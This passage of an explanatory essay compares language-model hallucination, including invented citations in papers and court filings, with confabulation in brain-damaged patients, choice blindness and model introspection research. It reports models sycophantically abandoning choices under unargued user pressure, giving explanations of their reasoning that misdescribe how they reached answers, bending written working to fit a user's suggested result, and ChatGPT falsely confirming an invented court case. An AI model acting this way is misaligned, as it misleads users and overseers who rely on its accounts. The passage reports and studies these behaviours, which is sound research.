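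Some of the difference is probably due to progress, since the newest models in the Stanford study came out about nine months after the newest ones in HalluHard. It is hard to say how much without running the same models on both tests. The results for Opus 4.5 with search suggest that the choice of check accounts for much of the difference, since 7% of its research claims failed the first check and nearly 30% failed the second.

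### Counting false citations in papers and courts

Invented references in published work became more common even as the best models improved. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large online collections, and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references in 2025 alone were to works that don't exist. These invented references were more common in fields that had quickly taken up AI, in papers whose wording showed signs of AI assistance, and among small teams and early-career researchers. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

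The false references also gave disproportionate credit to scholars who were already prominent. One would expect this if models attach made-up titles to names that occur often in their training data, much as Haiku attached a real title to Karpathy's name.

The rate of invented references in biomedical papers has risen more than twelvefold since 2023, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, commented on the apparent conflict with the Stanford results in UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*. He thinks false references have probably increased because more people use language models, and not always the newest ones.

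Courts have had a similar increase. Damien Charlotin, a legal scholar in Paris, keeps a public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions that deal with invented material. He normally includes a case only if a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, though he also includes some decisions in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. Most entries involve false citations, but some concern other AI-generated arguments.

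Charlotin's list had 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 4 June 2026 it had 1,545, according to TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). In October 2026 Vaquill, a company that sells legal software, counted 1,492 entries from the United States alone. That month, Hetzscholdt's *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (2026) put the number of court cases with sanctions at over 2,000. If that figure comes from Charlotin's list, it is probably the total number of entries, some of which ended without a sanction.

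The list more than doubled in under six months, but this does not mean that models became twice as unreliable. An invented case is listed only if someone uses AI to prepare a filing, the model invents something, and nobody removes it before the filing reaches the court. The judge or the other side must then notice it, the court must mention it in a decision, and Charlotin must learn of that decision. A change at any of these steps can affect the total.

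Suppose people prepare 10,000 filings with AI in one year, 10% of the drafts contain an invented case, and half of those drafts reach the court unchecked. The courts then receive 500 filings with invented cases. If the number of AI-assisted filings rises to 100,000, the share of drafts with an invented case falls to 2%, and half of those still go unchecked, the courts will receive 1,000 such filings, twice as many as before, even though the model's error rate is a fifth of what it was.

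In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, the Stanford policy researcher Riana Pfefferkorn analysed the American entries. In a passage that Willison quoted in October 2025, she wrote that most of these filings came from people representing themselves. She linked this to the cost of lawyers, which leads many people to rely on free or cheap AI tools. People without a lawyer may also find it harder to check a citation. A year later, Vaquill found a lawyer named as the responsible party in 587 of the American entries, about 39%.

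The list also misses an unknown number of cases. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) notes that courts do not detect every invention, and that the 719 entries at that time were a tiny fraction of all American lawsuits. Judges who know about the problem may look up more citations, which would raise the count even if the number of false citations stayed the same.

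If everyone who used AI looked up each citation before filing, the count would fall sharply without any change to the models. But this would not catch misdescriptions of real decisions, which made up most of the errors in HalluHard when models could search. Schwartz's filing also misdescribed real decisions. Castel found that, of the real decisions it cited, one supported the point it was cited for, another did so in part, and the rest did not.

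## A patient who remembered every date: confabulation after brain damage

Psychiatrists described confabulation in patients with brain damage more than a century before anyone used the word for language models. Medical Xpress' *Do you remember what you did on March 13, 1985?* describes one such patient, a 68-year-old man whom researchers in Paris call LM. When they asked him the question in the title, he said he had spent the day in the Senart Forest, where he used to go often with his family. He also said he had worn shorts and a T-shirt on the first day of summer in 1979.

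LM had drunk heavily for more than 30 years and had Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe loss of memory caused by a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1). The syndrome affects memory and learning far more than other mental abilities. Many patients with it confabulate, so LM's false memories were not surprising in themselves.

In *Do you remember what you did on March 13, 1985?*, a case study of LM, Dalla Barba and Decaix (2009) report that healthy people and confabulating patients usually answer "I don't know" to such questions, but LM consistently gave a false memory. His brain scan was unremarkable, and the researchers could not trace his answers to any more basic mental deficit. They called his condition confabulatory hypermnesia, hypermnesia being an abnormally good memory.

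### Does confabulation fill gaps in memory?

Filling gaps in memory can't be the whole explanation of confabulation, because most confabulating patients will give a false account of yesterday but say that they don't know what they did on 13 March 1985. The psychiatrists Bonhoeffer and Pick proposed in the early 1900s that patients make up memories to fill gaps, perhaps to avoid the embarrassment of not knowing, and de Boer and colleagues still define confabulations as false memories that fill gaps. If that were all patients were doing, LM would be typical, because almost everyone has forgotten what they did on an ordinary day in 1985.

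Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues tested this in patients with severe amnesia (*Forms of confabulation*, 2012). They gave 19 patients a questionnaire that included questions whose correct answer was "I don't know". All 19 confabulated on the questionnaire, but hardly ever on those questions. The researchers also asked 25 patients about 15 people, places and things that do not exist, such as Princess Lolita, a town called Bleumont and a "watercove". Only five patients invented any answers, and the whole group gave 15 out of a possible 375 (4%).

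Nahum and colleagues did find some support for the old idea. Patients who invented answers about things like Princess Lolita also tended to confabulate more on the questionnaire, with a correlation of 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect match. But this result depends heavily on one man, who had the highest score on both tests. He said he was a spy and that armed soldiers had landed in his garden by helicopter. The published scores of the other 14 patients who took both tests give a correlation of only about 0.30.

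The pattern is less clear in patients who confabulate a great deal. Dalla Barba, Brazzarola and colleagues studied 13 of them in *A longitudinal study of confabulation* (2016), using a test of 165 questions called the Confabulation Battery. For thirty of the questions, such as what Marilyn Monroe's father did, the right answer is "I don't know". The patients gave more false answers to these thirty than to questions about the date or the meanings of words, but they got them right about as often as questions about basic personal facts, such as their age.

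*Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) describes a patient who falls somewhere between LM and the usual pattern. C was a 61-year-old man whom a neighbour found collapsed on the pavement in the early 2000s. He thought the year was 1976 and that he was 42. On the battery, he scored 11 for confabulation on ordinary questions about events in his life and 5 on questions that call for "I don't know". In answer to one of these, he said he had been working the year before as an aircraft technician, a job he had held 30 years earlier.

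Two healthy people averaged 2 on the same questions, so they too sometimes answered instead of admitting ignorance. A patient with frontal lobe damage, whom Kopelman classed as non-confabulating, scored 5, the same as C. Answering a few impossible questions is therefore not enough to identify a confabulating patient, and LM stood out because he answered them consistently.

M.L., a 55-year-old woman with damage to the front of her brain, was more like LM. *Are brain damaged people who confabulate even trying to remember?* (Jarrett, 2008) describes a study of her by Gian Zannino and colleagues. When they asked her what job Baudelaire's sister had, which is an impossible question, she said "tailor". She confabulated as much on easy questions as on hard ones, unlike two other patients with frontal damage and five healthy people.

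M.L. also made mistakes in tasks that did not depend on remembering her past. She added features when copying a simple line drawing, and gave the origins of words when asked to define them. Zannino's team suggested that she often did not try to remember, because she could not select the mental process that a task required. Her copying errors are good evidence for this, since the drawing was in front of her and there was no gap in memory to fill.

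Gap-filling may explain some answers, and perhaps some patients, but most patients don't confabulate just because they have a gap in memory. We also need to explain why the typical patient invents a story about yesterday but not about a day in 1985.

### Habits, misplaced events and invented stories

When asked what they did yesterday, hospital patients who confabulate often say that they went to work or had dinner at home as usual. In the study by Dalla Barba and colleagues, 37% of confabulations were habits or other repeated events that the patient took for a single occasion. Another 19% were real events in the wrong time or place, and 18% were confusions with other events or people. A further 18% were plausible stories with no recognisable link to real events, and bizarre stories were rare.

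Patients asked about yesterday can easily think of a routine, which they usually can't when asked about 13 March 1985. LM's answer still partly matches a routine, because he often used to go to the Senart Forest. He seems to have attached a habit to a date for which other patients would have had no answer.

Such ordinary stories are hard to recognise as false. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015) describes a patient, MG, who was waiting for a brain scan when he told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital to accompany a friend who was being admitted. The radiologist did not suspect that the friend was invented. Another patient, who was 67, said that her illness had started with a sore throat, that she couldn't go to school and that her mother had called the doctor. A listener who didn't know her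 age could believe the story.

Confabulations can also be stable. The 13 patients in the longitudinal study took the battery again about a year later. They confabulated again on 45% of the questions they had confabulated on before, and 73% of these repeated confabulations had the same type of content. About a third of the original confabulations therefore recurred in a similar form. Patients with such poor memories were probably not recalling their answers from the year before.

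Nahum and colleagues distinguish four forms of confabulation, and a patient may have more than one. The table shows how many of their patients had each form. All the patients had severe amnesia, so the figures do not apply to people with brain damage in general.

| Form | What the patient does | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions | Adds more wrong words than healthy people do when recalling a list | 9 of 27 |
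| Momentary | Gives false accounts in conversation or in answer to questions | 19 of 19 |
| Behaviourally spontaneous | Also acts on the false ideas, and is confused about the time, place or situation | 10 of 29 |
| Fantastic | Tells nonsensical or impossible stories | 1 of 29 |

Intrusions had no clear connection with the other forms of confabulation. One patient added 20 wrong words to a list but did not invent answers to questions about things that do not exist. The self-described spy added only one wrong word.

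When someone challenges a false memory, the patient may add another to defend it. Henry, who said he had been married for four months, explained his four children by saying they were adopted. Bortolotti calls the claim about his marriage a primary confabulation and the claim about adoption a secondary one. Henry understood the objection and answered it, but he kept a false belief about his marriage and gave up a true one about his children. Healthy people also give mistaken explanations of their own choices.

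### Schnider's reality filter

Some patients act on their false memories. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes a retired psychiatrist who was in hospital after an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) burst in her brain. She was convinced that she worked at the hospital, and kept leaving her therapy sessions to see her patients. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, five patients repeatedly tried to leave for work. Another patient believed that he had to arrange a funeral for his wife and daughter, who both visited him regularly.

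Schnider proposes that the brain normally checks whether a memory applies to the present before the person becomes aware of it. If this "reality filter" fails, an old memory feels as relevant as a current one. The psychiatrist really had treated patients, but she no longer did.

Schnider's team tested the idea with a picture-recognition task. Patients look at a long series of drawings, some of which appear more than once, and say whether each drawing has already appeared in that series. They can do this by familiarity alone. Up to an hour later, they do the task again with the same drawings in a different order. Every drawing is now familiar, so they have to distinguish those that have already appeared in the new series from those they remember only from the first.

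The researchers measure the confusion as

TCC = FP₂/H₂ − FP₁/H₁

TCC stands for temporal context confusion. H is the number of repeated drawings that the patient correctly recognises, and FP is the number of false positives, or new drawings that the patient wrongly calls repeats. The subscripts refer to the two series. If a patient recognises 30 repeats in each series but makes 3 false positives in the first and 18 in the second, the TCC is 0.6 − 0.1, or 0.5. Subtracting the first ratio adjusts for patients who make many false positives even when there is no earlier series to confuse with the current one.

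In Nahum and colleagues' study, patients who acted on their confabulations had an average TCC of 0.52, compared with 0.18 for the other amnesic patients. Both groups also had to predict which of two faces would have a black disc on its nose. The disc stayed with the same face for several turns and then moved to the other. After it failed to appear where they expected it, the patients who acted on their confabulations chose the same face again 74% of the time, compared with 24% for the others. The psychiatrist similarly did not change her mind when she failed to find her patients.

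Patients who confuse reality in this way usually have damage in the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobes, or in areas directly connected to it. The same region is active when healthy people do repeated rounds of the picture task. Scalp electrodes show that healthy people's brains respond differently after 200 to 300 milliseconds when a drawing is familiar from the old series but has not yet appeared in the new one. Activity linked to recognising the drawing comes later, at 400 to 600 milliseconds.

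When patients could again tell apart the two series in the picture task, they stopped confabulating and knew where they were. This makes it more likely that the task measures something involved in the disorder, and not just the general effects of brain damage.

Schnider does not claim that a faulty filter explains every confabulation, and only a relatively small proportion of patients who give false answers to questions have one. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, slowness at switching between tasks best predicted how often patients confabulated on the questionnaire, accounting for 70% of the variation. This slowness fits the case of M.L., who used the wrong mental process for defining words, better than a failure to separate past from present does. It is also unclear how a faulty filter would explain LM's confabulations, since a question about one day in 1985 does not require him to decide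 what applies now.

The location of the damage does not determine who will confabulate, either. Only a minority of people with the typical orbitofrontal damage confuse reality for long, and nearly all of those who do eventually recover. Schnider suggests that more than one brain area may be able to do the filtering, or that other areas learn to do it.

### Dalla Barba's account

Dalla Barba and La Corte doubt that the brain could check a memory, such as last night's dinner at a restaurant, in 200 to 300 milliseconds. They also object that the picture task covers only minutes, while patients confabulate about much longer periods. More broadly, they complain that theories of this kind treat the frontal lobe as a little person in the head who already knows which memories are true.

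The objection about speed is weaker than it looks, because in Schnider's account the filter establishes only whether the memory applies to the present, not whether the dinner took place. The filter could also work without a little person. In monkeys, some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex fire when an expected reward fails to arrive, and Schnider thinks the human brain uses a similar signal to mark a memory as no longer relevant. The objection about time is harder to answer, because confusing two sets of drawings seen within an hour is very different from believing that one still has a job from decades ago.

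Dalla Barba and La Corte explain confabulation as a fault in what they call temporal consciousness, the experience of having a personal past, present and future. They think it depends on the hippocampus, a part of the brain essential for remembering events. It normally lets a person pick out a particular walk from all the walks they have taken. In confabulating patients, memories of single events are lost or out of reach, but better-established memories of routines remain. The patient then experiences a routine as a single event, such as going to work yesterday.

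An experiment by Serra and colleagues supports this. Patients saw some items once and others four times. Those who confabulated tended to treat the repeated items as if they had seen them only once, but other patients with amnesia did not. The theory also explains why patients make similar mistakes about the future. One man in hospital, who used a wheelchair, said he was going to work the next day.

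The theory makes the risky prediction that patients whose hippocampus is completely destroyed on both sides will have amnesia but will not confabulate. Dalla Barba and La Corte cite a review of 79 confabulating patients, none of whom had damage to the hippocampus. Schnider disagrees and cites confabulating patients with severe damage to it, including one with encephalitis (inflammation of the brain). Dalla Barba and La Corte reply that the inflammation was only mild on one side of this patient's brain. The case therefore does not refute their prediction, but it shows that extensive damage to the hippocampus does not always prevent confabulation.

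Schnider acknowledges that the two theories are partly compatible. His better explains why some patients act on their false ideas, and Dalla Barba's better explains why the ideas are so often habits. Neither explains LM satisfactorily. Dalla Barba proposes that LM's temporal consciousness had expanded beyond the usual limits of time and detail, but this mostly restates what was unusual about him.

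### What triggers an invention in patients and models

De Boer and colleagues list parallels between human confabulation and the errors of language models. For example, they say that patients confabulate partly because of gaps in memory, and models do so partly because of gaps in their training data. They stress that the resemblance is in behaviour, since a model predicts text and has no memories of its own life.

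The patient studies suggest that most patients need more than a gap in memory to confabulate. They also need a routine or an old event that could serve as an answer. Some models behave similarly. Claude 3.5 Haiku named a paper when asked about the well-known Andrej Karpathy, but not when asked about the less familiar Josh Batson. In both the patients and the model, a familiar subject seems to make a false answer more likely. The patient LM is more like DeepSeek-V3, which gave three different dates for a birthday it did not know. The term "gap-filling" therefore describes LM and DeepSeek-V3 better than it describes the typical patient.

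This does not mean that patients and models invent things by the same process. Haiku's error involved features that suppress its default refusal, and nobody has found an equivalent in the brain. Slowness at switching tasks and confusion between past and present have no obvious equivalents in Haiku.

### What they invent

Patients mostly confabulate about themselves. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, 18 of 19 patients gave false accounts of events in their lives or of their present situation, but only 5 gave false answers to questions of fact. Models mostly invent general facts, such as court cases, birthdays and the titles of papers. Many confabulating patients remain fairly reliable on facts of this kind.

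Patients and models both usually invent plausible things, drawing on what is common in the patient's routines or the model's training text. But many of the patients' false memories were once true. C had worked as an aircraft technician and married a woman in Lancaster, whereas the Varghese case that ChatGPT invented for Steven Schwartz had never existed. Haiku's mistake about Karpathy is closer to C's, because Haiku attached the title of a real paper to the wrong person.

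In the longitudinal study, patients confabulated again on 45% of the same questions after a year. This is evidence against De Boer and colleagues' claim that repetition is not characteristic of confabulation in people or in models. Models also repeat some wrong answers however often someone asks. Repetition makes an error look like a settled memory or a known fact, so consistency is weak evidence that an answer is true.

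### Whether "I don't know" survives

Most confabulating patients can still say "I don't know", as they did when asked about Princess Lolita and usually did when asked about days in the distant past. They don't say it when a false memory comes to mind. LM and M.L. had largely lost the ability to say it even on questions like the one about Princess Lolita, where abstaining is easier, at least on the questions that researchers reported.

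Models vary much more, and their developers and users can change how often they abstain. The small GPT-5 model declined most SimpleQA questions when it was free to do so, but hardly any when instructed to guess. A scoring rule may therefore explain why a model invents an answer, but it is not a plausible explanation of LM's day in the forest. The closest human equivalent is the theory that patients invent answers to avoid embarrassment, but it does not explain why they readily admit they have never heard of Bleumont.

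### Belief and action

Patients who confabulate are sincere, and some show it through their actions. Dalla Barba and La Corte describe a man, MB, who said that a taxi was waiting downstairs to take him to buy clothes, and tried to leave his hospital room. His attempt to leave is better evidence of belief than anything he could have said. ChatGPT's confirmation to Schwartz that the Varghese case was real was only another statement from the same source.

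Some models can now act, for example by writing and running software. A model that builds a program around a nonexistent package is relying on its own invention, much as MB relied on the taxi, so the comparison is closer than it was for a chatbot that only answered questions. But when the program fails, the error message enters the model's context and can lead it to try something else, whereas the psychiatrist kept looking for her patients even though she never found any. Neither the reliance nor the correction proves that the model believes anything, because a program can use and discard false information without having beliefs.

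De Boer and colleagues also say that models lack built-in awareness of whether their output is true. If "awareness" means having information about likely errors, this claim is too strong, because researchers have found such information in several models, although it is often incomplete and does not always affect the answer. These findings do not settle whether models lack awareness in the sense of conscious experience.

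### What restores accuracy

Many patients improve with time. According to Kopelman, unprompted confabulation usually subsides between nine months and three years after it begins, and sometimes sooner. In an earlier study by Schnider's team, seven of eight patients eventually stopped confabulating. But the 13 patients in the longitudinal study, whose condition was already chronic, gave 471 false answers in the first test and 396 a year later, a difference that could be due to chance. Recovery may depend on the cause and location of the damage, and most of those 13 patients did not have the orbitofrontal damage that Schnider studies.

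A model does not recover with time, but its errors can depend on earlier statements in a conversation, which are easy to remove. GPT-4 rejected most of its own false reasons when researchers asked about them in a new session. Henry's false claim about the length of his marriage did not come only from something said earlier in the conversation, so doctors cannot remove it by starting a new one. Patients can repeat a confabulation a year later, when they have probably forgotten the first interview.

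De Boer and colleagues suggest helping patients with feedback from other people and with questions such as "Is this reliable?" They compare this to checking a model's answer against other models or documents. The cases give some reason to doubt that such help would work for patients like these. Henry made a second false statement when asked about his children, and the psychiatrist did not believe she was a patient even though she was in a hospital. The benefit of outside evidence is clearer for models. Web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average error rate on HalluHard. Asking a model whether it is sure is less dependable, as Schwartz discovered.

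They also compare dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, with a model's temperature setting, though they say the likeness is only functional. Schnider's work gives the comparison some support. Healthy people made more false positives in a difficult version of the picture task after taking L-DOPA, which the brain turns into dopamine, than after taking a drug that blocks dopamine. But L-DOPA made people more likely to accept an old picture as a current one, while a higher temperature makes a model more likely to choose improbable words.

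## A swapped choice: how people and models explain what they did

Healthy people also give false accounts of themselves, sometimes within seconds of making a choice. In an online experiment, a participant compared two chatbot answers about why people associate Lucifer with the morning star. One answer was that the link comes from the planet Venus. The other was that Lucifer is a planet, and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant picked the answer about Venus. On the next page, the participant saw the other answer labelled as their choice and was asked why they had chosen it. The participant praised it as specific and accurate, and cited the line about the brightest object.

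Psychologists call it choice blindness when people fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice. People who miss the swap often give reasons for the choice they did not make. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested people and language models for choice blindness because developers use the preferences of both to train new models.

### Stockings, a shovel and photographs of faces

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. As Wu recounts, people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position. They talked about differences between the stockings instead.

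Their answers may have been partly right. If the last pair did seem finer to someone, "it seemed finer" was true, and the person was wrong only about what caused that impression.

Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux reported a clearer case in the 1970s. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of a patient's brain to treat his epilepsy. The researchers showed a chicken's claw to the half that controlled his speech and a snowy scene to the other half, then asked him to point to matching pictures. He pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The speaking half had not seen the snow, so it had no access to the reason he chose the shovel. The patient explained without hesitation that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

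Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found something similar in people with intact brains. In their 2005 experiment, participants chose between photographs of two faces, and the experimenters sometimes handed them the one they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. People do better when the subject matters to them, and participants in a later survey on moral and political questions noticed between a third and a half of the swaps. The swaps can also have lasting effects. Wu cites experiments in which people's later choices shifted towards the faces they had been handed, and in which reversing people's answers about politics shifted how they intended to vote.

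### Fifty people and 200 swaps

Wu recruited 50 participants through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Each participant compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses, and Wu's program swapped four of their choices. The page where participants gave their reasons showed only one response, without a letter, so they had to rely on memory to notice a swap.

They reported 18 of the 200 swaps, which means that 91% passed without an objection. Wu also sorted the reasons that people gave on the swapped trials:

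| What the participant wrote | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| That this was not the response they had chosen | 18 | 9% |
| Reasons that fit the response they had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fit the swapped response | 42 | 21% |
| Vague praise that could fit either | 71 | 35.5% |

Only about one swap in five produced an answer like the one about Lucifer. More often, people gave reasons for the response they had actually chosen. One participant praised the detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which appeared only in the original response. This person had apparently remembered the choice and paid little attention to the page, and the reason they gave may have been the true one.

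Some people also noticed swaps but didn't report them. Nine participants who had reported no swaps described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu cites a 2025 study by Grassi and colleagues, who measured people's pupils during a choice-blindness task and found signs that some had detected swaps they did not report. Wu replies that this makes no difference to a company that collects preferences, because an unreported error leaves the same wrong record whether or not the participant noticed it. But it matters a great deal for judging whether people know their own reasons, because the 91% counts all unreported swaps, including some that participants noticed.

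The participants also had little reason to care, since they were judging unfamiliar texts for a small payment. Many of the pairs must have been close, because participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%. We can't infer much from these results about a doctor who has chosen a treatment and will be held responsible for the choice.

The experiment suggests that the people who supplied existing training data would miss many errors in it. It does not show that the data are wrong, because nobody deliberately swaps choices when companies collect preferences. To test the effect of such errors, Wu trained small scoring models on preferences after reversing some of them at random. When 10% were reversed, accuracy on the usual test fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily overlook. Reversing between a sixth and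 a third of the preferences halved the gap between the scores of better and worse responses.

### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

Wu then gave 200 pairs of responses to each of fifteen models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. For each pair, the model chose a response and explained why. In the next message, Wu congratulated the model on choosing the other response and asked it to elaborate.

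Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 objected in 99 of 100 cases. In the remaining case, it had chosen response B and called A unhelpful and repetitive. When told it had preferred A, it replied that A was stronger because it directly addressed the request, and that B went off on a confusing tangent.

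Comparing the 1.5% with the 91% does not show that models know their own choices better than people do. The model's choice and reasons were still in its context, a few lines above the false statement, so it only had to compare two pieces of text to catch the error. A person with a note on the desk reading "I chose B because it suggests a solution" would also catch nearly every swap. The deception was different too, because participants saw a substituted text, whereas the models received a false statement from a user. A model may go along with such a statement for the same reason it goes along with other things users say.

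Wu made the comparison harder by asking for only a letter in the first reply, with no reasons. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false statement 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Three other models also became significantly worse, one improved, and six still caught almost every error. Wu concludes that some models had been checking the new message against their earlier reasons, while others went back to the original responses. But R1 still had a record of its choice, because the letter was in its context. Perhaps a single letter did less to counter the user's statement than a paragraph of argument had.

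In another version, the user correctly stated the model's choice, said the other response was much better, and suggested that the model reconsider. This tests for sycophancy, a model's tendency to give way to the user's view regardless of the evidence. Across thirteen models, the median model gave way 91.4% of the time; a coding error spoiled the test for the other two. Most of these models abandoned their choice even though they could state it correctly.

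Reversing a verdict was not always an error, since the pairs had no objectively right answer and many were close. A person might also yield to a confident colleague on such a question, and Wu did not test people under the same pressure. But the user offered no argument, so a model that reversed nine verdicts in ten had nothing new about the responses to weigh.

None of the fifteen models was a current frontier model. Queen and Zou found that by September 2026 newer models had largely stopped giving up correct answers when a user objected, but had become more likely to praise whatever the user prefers. Wu's test is closer to the praise finding because it concerns preferences rather than facts.

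### How Claude added 36 and 59

DeepSeek-V3 argued for B and then just as readily for A, so at least one set of reasons had little to do with how it had chosen. An explanation is faithful if it names what produced the answer, and checking this usually requires some knowledge of what happened inside the model.

Anthropic's researchers found out how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 to get 95. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the network worked along two paths at once. One estimated the total as somewhere near 92. The other worked out the last digit, using something like a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the two results gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

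When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method and it is a good way to check the sum, so the reply justifies the answer, but it misdescribes how the network got it. Anthropic suggests that Haiku learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without that guidance.

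Haiku's explanation was less accurate on a harder problem, which was to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The user mentioned having worked out the answer as 4, and Haiku's written working gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes the product 4. The researchers found that the network had got 0.8 by dividing the user's answer by 5. When they changed the suggested answer, the working changed to fit it. Sycophancy had shaped the reasoning as well as the final answer. On an easier problem, finding the square root of 0.64, the written steps matched the computation, and a wrong suggestion did not change the result.

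These examples establish that a model's account can be false when its answer is right. They don't establish how often that happens.

### A secret number

In one kind of guessing game, a model's account of its choice cannot be true. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gave Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". A person who followed this instruction would then have a number in mind.

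The models had no such number, or at least none that differed between games, because the internal state of a model like this depends only on the text so far, and that text was the same in every game. Yet when Shkolnikov asked which option they had chosen, the models named one, and over many games their answers ranged across all ten.

The models could keep track of a secret choice when the prompt stated one. If it said the choice was option 8, they later gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. Shkolnikov also let the sampler pick an option and left the result in the transcript. The models' later answers matched that option about 99% of the time, and when asked to explain the choice, they gave reasons for whichever option the sampler had picked. If the prompt had supplied a reason, they repeated it instead.

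A model may lean towards certain numbers in every game, and its explanation could truthfully describe that leaning. But the explanation cannot explain why one game produced a 3 and the next an 8, because the difference came from a random draw. The same is true of any answer a chatbot samples from several likely ones. The chatbot writes its explanation afterwards, with the answer already in the context, much as the participants in Wu's experiment wrote their reasons with the swapped response in front of them.

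This argument applies only to models that answer straight away. A reasoning model could write down a number in its reasoning before replying "DONE". If that reasoning stayed in its context, the model would have made a real choice.

### Putting a word in Claude's mouth

An explanation can also be true by accident. In *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, Bernecker (2017) imagines a hypochondriac who seems to remember having had thyroid cancer, with little or no evidence. He did have it, but nobody ever detected it. Bernecker argues that this is still confabulation because the illness did not cause the apparent memory. Similarly, a model that describes itself as a transformer, the usual design for language models, is correct, but it may only be repeating what training taught it to say.

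Researchers can test for a causal link by changing a model's internal state and checking whether its reports change with it. Lindsey (2026) did this with several Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey recorded the network's internal numbers when it was about to write about a particular word, such as "bread", and subtracted the average for other words. This left a pattern that represented bread, which Lindsey used to steer the network, as other researchers had done with features for known names.

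One of these experiments resembles the swapped photographs more closely than Wu's does. Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but forced the reply to be an unrelated word, "bread". The transcript then showed "bread" as Claude's answer, with no record of any other choice. When Lindsey asked whether it had meant to say "bread", Claude said it was an accident.

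Claude could have inferred that it had not chosen the word from how poorly the word fit the sentence. But when Lindsey added the bread pattern to the network's state while Claude read the sentence, Claude claimed the word as its own. Across 50 such cases, adding the matching pattern made Claude disown the forced word less often. Adding it after the forced reply had no such effect. Claude's answer therefore depended partly on the network's state before the reply, not just on the text.

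Claude also invented a reason why bread had come to mind, then backed away from it as too strange. In another example, the invented reason was more plausible and Claude stood by it. So a single reply could contain both a claim that tracked the model's earlier state and an invented explanation of that state.

### Injected thoughts

Lindsey also told the models that a researcher might inject a thought into their network, and asked whether they detected one. A reply counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the injected word and then identified it correctly. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

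Many of the failures were odd. With the pattern for "ocean", Claude denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm. When the injection was too strong, Claude wrote about the concept instead of answering. In successful replies, Lindsey counts only the detection and the naming of the word as verified. Claude often added that the thought felt intrusive or came from outside, but the experiment can't confirm that.

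*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment on large open models. The models often detected that something was wrong but could not identify it, and they then tended to guess a common, concrete word such as "apple". This suggests that detecting an injection and naming it are separate steps. A model might detect a general disturbance and then name the right word only because the injected pattern makes that word more likely. Like such a model, the man with the shovel had a real event to explain but no access to its cause.

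Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that even detecting an injection counts as introspection. For them, an introspective report must depend on something in the model's internal state that an outsider could not work out from the input. The model must also represent its own state as a state, for example as "my normal processing was disturbed". A program that prints a warning whenever some internal number gets too large would detect many injections without representing its own state in this way.

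Lindsey's experiment meets the first condition, because the injection is not in the text. Singh and colleagues examined what the models were detecting by adding trials in which they injected nothing but began the prompt by telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had seemed to detect injections much as Claude did, often reported an injected thought on these trials too. When the researchers offered "manipulation of the text" as a separate answer, Llama still favoured "injection", and Qwen mostly replied that nothing had happened. Both models may have been detecting only that something was unusual.

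That is a fair objection to the claim that these models can tell when someone has altered their activations. Singh and colleagues accept that it is less decisive against introspection in general. A person may know they have a tune in their head without knowing whether they heard it that morning or made it up. Singh and colleagues also could not run the test on Claude, because outsiders cannot inject anything into its network.

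They found a more basic flaw in other introspection experiments, in which researchers ask a model to predict labels derived from its internal state. Simple classifiers that saw only the input predicted those labels at least as well as the models did. In one test, researchers asked Llama 3 70B how strongly it held to a known fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, when a prompt contradicted it. The model was right 46% of the time, while a classifier that saw just two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% of the time. A model could pass such a test by using the input alone, without drawing on its internal state.

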